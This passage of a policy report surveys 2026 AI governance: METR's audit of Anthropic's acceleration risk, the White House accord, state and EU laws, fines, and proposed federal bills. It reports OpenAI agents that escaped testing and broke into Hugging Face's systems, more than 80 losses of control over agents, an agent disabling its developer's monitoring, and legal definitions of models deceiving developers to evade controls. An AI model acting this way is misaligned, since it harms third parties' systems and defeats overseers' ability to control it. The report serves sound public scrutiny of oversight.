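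METR also compared the public version of the August risk report with a private one. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even a long and detailed disclosure can therefore leave readers with an impression far from what the company's own data suggest, though this doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The three newest models in METR's data were all unreleased.

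#### What Anthropic removed

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say only that redactions existed and which conclusions depended on the redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other labs how to speed up. The second reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the danger the report was about. But a government body with cleared staff could read the full text without revealing it to rivals. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the text.

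#### How the company declared the threshold met

In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a document saying that this model probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the release document was about a single model and the prospectus was about the direction of the company's research.

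Acting on a forecast is the cautious choice when a danger grows quickly, because observed figures arrive late. But it also leaves the timing to the company's judgement, and outsiders can't tell whether 10 November was too early, too late or about right. The statement carried more weight in a prospectus than it would have in a blog post.

Under version 3.0, meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. The company chose to delay training and to wait 14 days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt from the wait. An engineer who uses a new model to find out why an older one makes mistakes could reasonably describe the work as safety work or as something else.

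### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
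- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord is better targeted than a pledge about public release because its first layer applies during training, when OpenAI's agents did their damage. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. Each company could therefore hire a different firm to check different things.

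The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on several, which CNA reports in the White House's words.

| Deadline | What the companies will do | How firm the wording is | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "Agreed to" | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls on how models behave, including unexpected access to computer systems | "Agreed to" | The announcement |
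| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for those controls | "Committed to" | Only what the company publishes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" | Whether the committee met, if the company says so |

The accord now sets dates and names specific acts, so it does much better on the first two questions for judging a pledge. But the order of its deadlines is awkward. Auditors will start work a month before the minimum standards are due, and a board committee that meets in mid-January may have nothing finished to review.

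The auditors' contracts will matter more than the dates. Judging by METR's work at Anthropic, an auditor needs to see unreleased models and internal records, and to be able to tell the public about serious problems without the company's permission. METR had most of that access but could not publish freely. It at least took no fee; an auditor that a lab hires and can replace has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

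The six signatories also leave out Microsoft and Amazon, which both build models, as well as every Chinese lab.

### Whether pledges lead to laws or replace them

Supporters of pledges see them as a trial run for regulation. Companies find out what a safeguard costs, officials learn which wording works, and legislators can later require what the better firms already do. The 2023 White House commitments were to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect, and the 2026 accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

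Safety frameworks are the best evidence for this view. Anthropic voluntarily published the first in 2023, the Seoul pledge made them common, and California and the EU have since built them into their rules. Some of the bills now in Congress would require continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, a stricter form of the accord's third layer. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, said she was more hopeful about a federal law than she had been a year earlier, but she credited public interest and the states' laws rather than the accord.

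Critics think that pledges reduce the pressure to pass laws. Politicians can announce that they have acted, and companies can point to their signatures when somebody proposes a rule. After signing the accord, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that it should give people more confidence in the labs' technology, months before any auditor had started work.

What happened to the 2023 commitments partly supports the critics. They were a stopgap, but no federal law had replaced them when Trump won in November 2024. FedScoop then asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises under a president who had vowed to undo Biden's AI policy. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A pledge to a government is weaker once that government leaves office, and the companies had made no commitment to anyone else.

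That still doesn't show that the pledges prevented a law. Several states passed AI laws while the commitments were in place. In Washington, Trump had opposed new AI rules long before the accord, and Congress had failed to agree on any. The accord probably made little difference to whether a federal law passed in 2026, though it may affect what a later one contains. If Congress copied the accord as it stands, the law would require audits without saying what auditors must examine or publish.

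Turning pledges into law can also weaken them. California now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a precise promise carries a legal risk that a vague one doesn't. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after that law took effect. Kaplan gave competition as the reason, and there is no public evidence that the law played a part, but it does give companies a reason to promise less. A law can avoid this problem by setting the minimum contents of a framework.

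## Laws that bind AI developers

A law can bind a lab that has made no voluntary commitments, and the lab can't change it on its own. A law's effect depends on which models and events it covers, whether anyone enforces it, and how severe the penalties are.

### The main laws

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU market | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The same developers, if their models have a link to New York | Public services in mainland China that could influence opinion |
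| Main duties | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for the most advanced models, reducing risks of large-scale harm | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Similar, plus registration and faster incident reports | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch |
| Enforcer | The European Commission's AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | The Cyberspace Administration of China |
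| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |
| Use so far | Requests for information since August 2026 | No announced penalty | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Routine, with hundreds of services filed |

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to reduce a risk and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market. Amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028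 for AI built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The delay doesn't affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

The AI Office used those powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In the other, it contacted more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, though the law gives models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The office may struggle to follow up on the answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended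 at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030.

**California.** SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would reach in about a month. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers must only disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must then follow what they have published, but the law doesn't specify how safe a model must be, so they largely set their own rules.

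The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. In February it alleged that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed OpenAI's threshold for high hacking risk and that the company had released it without the required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI disputed this. In September the group said OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California has not announced a penalty in either case.

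New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match California's definitions, but developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office can also write detailed rules, so New York can adapt without passing another law (Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Illinois has a similar law that takes effect on the same day and also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

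Since August 2023, companies in China have had to complete a security assessment and filing before offering a covered service to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and make sure the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. Most of the 31 risks in the standard concern content, such as political speech, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. China therefore has the strictest pre-release requirements, but they were designed mainly to control the content of models' output. The rules also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public.

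### What the fines amount to

OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025. California's largest penalty for one violation would come to

$1 million ÷ $13,000 million ≈ 0.008%

of that, or what the company earned in about 40 minutes. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, the same penalty is at most 0.2% of revenue. The EU's maximum would be 3% of $13 billion, or $390 million, which is 11 days of revenue.

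An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set fines of $10 million and $30 million, Mondaq reports, but negotiations with the governor cut them by 90%. A breach may still hurt a company much more than a single fine would, because the state can fine it for several violations and an investigation can expose embarrassing documents. But a lab that weighed only the fine against the cost of delaying a major release would have little reason to wait.

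### The incident that California's law missed

California's legislators wrote SB 53 partly so that the state would hear about dangerous incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a state emergency official told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Mission Local, 2026). The public learned of the breach because the two companies chose to disclose it.

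Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and thereby shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The breach may have met the first two conditions, but the third is much harder to establish. Officials would often need the details in an incident report to decide whether the law required the company to submit one.

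A stricter bill, SB 1047, might have worked better. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after critics called the dangers hypothetical. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the breach. He was defending his own bill while running for Congress, but the audits would have addressed a real weakness, because OpenAI decided how much its outside investigators could examine.

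Newsom has since changed course. In September 2026 he signed two laws that set standards for independent AI audits and create a register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). He also ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened too. It proposes that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording closely fits the Hugging Face breach, but it would be less useful against an agent that damages a system without exposing confidential information.

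### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. The case tests whether general laws can reach conduct that the state's AI law missed. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
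- **Public nuisance.** He argues that unsafe development and testing endangers a large part of the community, and that this danger outweighs the social value of the work.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would be

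80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

Courts can count far more violations when a company has misled the public. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh, because judges counted each misleading communication as a separate violation.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. It pointed to its published investigations and stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The complaint about unequal treatment may be fair, but it is a weak defence, because if every lab knew that agents could escape, it is easier to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen an escape.

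The nuisance claim is harder to predict. A California appeals court largely upheld such a claim against former makers of lead paint in 2017, but a judge in Orange County rejected one against opioid makers in 2021. No court has yet ruled on the claims against OpenAI, and a contested case could take years. By then the company may have replaced the relevant models and test systems several times. Bonta says OpenAI has not fully handed over its records, and the suit could still force it to do so.

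### Powers that Congress might create

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The main proposals would give the government quite different powers.

| Proposal | New power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | The Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA would review models before release, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations | 30 days, with a possible 30 more; release can go ahead if the government misses its deadline |
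| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident | Excludes incidents in structured testing |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government could block releases it judges unsafe | Companies could challenge a decision in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | The government could block a dangerous model | It must show a court that catastrophe is imminent |
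| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new agency exists | Depends on how officials read a broad definition |

The FRONTIER Act would intrude most on a lab's internal work, because its emergency power covers internal use. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also require incident reports and independent audits. Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, sets a similar standard of danger but requires the government to persuade a judge. This requirement would protect companies from an order like the one Anthropic received in June. It could also delay action by days in an emergency, unless judges were ready to rule within hours.

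According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the Senate draft would also require companies to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could therefore be at fault even if no official had warned it about a particular model.

As drafted, the superintelligence ban could cover products already on sale if a model needs to meet only some of its criteria. Those criteria include the abilities to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission, and today's models already have both.

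#### What happens when the reviewer is late

MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a model and information about its training, tests and planned release. If the NSA didn't finish its review in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

American drug law once worked this way. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the regulator objected. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. After doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, Congress changed the law to require companies to get approval before selling a new drug.

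The AI bill allows only one extension, so an NSA reviewer couldn't keep delaying a decision as Kelsey did. But a rule that blocked every model until the NSA finished its review would let an understaffed or hostile agency delay a release indefinitely. Congress could reduce both risks by funding enough reviewers and letting a judge extend the deadline when reviewers have found a specific danger.

#### A bill that might miss the case behind it

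Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes conditions that the breach might not have met.

| Condition in the bill | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Training cost over $100 million in computing | Probably met |
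| The company offers the system to others | Not met by the unreleased model |
| The system earned at least $500 million in the previous year | Not met by either model, if each counts as a separate system |
| The incident happened outside structured testing | Doubtful, since it began in a test and spread beyond it |

The revenue condition could exclude even released models at first, because a lab's newest model has usually earned nothing in the previous year. The bill might then cover a model only after a more capable one had replaced it. A court could avoid this by treating a whole product, such as ChatGPT, as the system, or Congress could settle the point by counting the company's total revenue.

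A simple fix for the testing exclusion would be to base the reporting duty on where an incident's effects occur. The duty could read: "A developer must report any incident in which its model enters another party's computer system without permission, whether or not the incident began in a test." This would cover the breach but exclude planned attacks on simulated networks. The bill would need a second clause to cover an agent that disables its own developer's monitoring, which OpenAI says has happened.

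Broader reporting requirements could discourage companies from testing their models if every report led to a fine. Congress could instead punish concealment and exempt companies that report honestly, unless they were reckless.

The reporting deadline is also too long. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so Homeland Security could not have used such a report to order a shutdown in time. The bill's requirement that companies keep a working off-switch would be more useful, provided that it covered internal models and someone at the company noticed the attack.

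### The fight over state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which lets them add stricter rules. If Congress gave labs 15 days to report incidents, that rule would override New York's 72-hour deadline if it were a ceiling and leave it in place if it were a floor.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome ones. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* points out that such an order doesn't have the force of an act of Congress. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general had already opposed an attempt to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's office (2025).

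Supporters of a single national rule say that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 different ones, and that states lack the expertise to judge national security risks. For now, the conflict between the state laws is small. California and New York use the same thresholds, and a lab that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline also meets California's 15-day one. The text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack also lets California accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard. The case for preemption would be much stronger if states began to require incompatible tests, or if one state required what another prohibited.

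As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state laws. Anthropic's draft would partly override them, although the company said that section was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

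The November elections made a federal law more likely but didn't give Democrats enough votes to pass one alone. From January they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support the law. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. A compromise is therefore more likely to require reporting and audits than to create a broad power to stop development. States may act sooner, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments.

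### Should the powers be mandatory?

A compulsory rule applies even to labs that would not comply voluntarily. It also imposes similar costs on rivals, so a lab is less likely to lose customers by being careful. Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

The main objection is that officials may require the wrong thing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which acting early may entrench a bad rule and waiting may leave people exposed. It favours laws like SB 53, which let companies design their own safeguards but give the state ways to check them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also prefers compulsory transparency to detailed rules, because the technology changes faster than legislators can rewrite them.

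This approach works only if the state receives the evidence, and California's reporting rule did not achieve that in its first year. Arnold and Llerena suggest basing the trigger for each requirement on how burdensome the requirement is. A short report takes little work, so a law can require one for any surprising or dangerous event, while more burdensome requirements can have narrower triggers.

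The same reasoning supports strict limits on a power to block models. Opponents fear that a government could use it to punish a company it dislikes, as some suspected in June, or to favour that company's rivals. A standing law could reduce that danger by requiring published reasons and a quick appeal. Without such a law, officials can still use export controls against a lab, and those controls come with fewer safeguards. The United States may therefore realistically have to choose between defining the power in law and leaving officials to improvise it.

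### Can one jurisdiction move a global company?

National and state laws have changed how AI labs operate, though some people dismiss these laws because labs work worldwide. After Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users. The company restored access four weeks later, after it had added an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. In China, Baidu showed its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but waited for official approval before opening it to everyone at the end of August. California's SB 53 led Anthropic to publish a separate compliance framework before the law took effect, and two other states then copied much of the law.

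California has unusual influence because several leading labs are based there. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The weaker SB 53 has had no such visible effect. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all US venture capital, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That doesn't prove companies would have stayed under the stricter bill. The money also gives the state a reason to be lenient with the labs, since half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

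Companies may also respond to a strict rule by withholding or delaying products where it applies, so it is no safer to assume they will follow it everywhere. In 2024 Meta withheld its Llama models that could process images from users based in the EU, citing uncertainty about European regulation, but released them elsewhere. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU by about six months because of a competition law. Meta also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it complies.

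The legal scholar Anu Bradford explains much of this difference in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Companies tend to apply one market's strict rule worldwide when they can't give up that market and separate versions would be costly or impractical. A company can easily label AI-generated images in Europe and leave them unlabeled elsewhere. Secure training is harder to limit to one market, because a lab usually trains one model for the whole world, and a safeguard that stops its agents from escaping protects people everywhere.

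A legislature that wants influence abroad should therefore focus on what a lab does before it makes local versions, such as how it protects model weights, monitors its agents and tests a new model. Current laws cover parts of this work, but regulators still rely heavily on the labs to report what happened.
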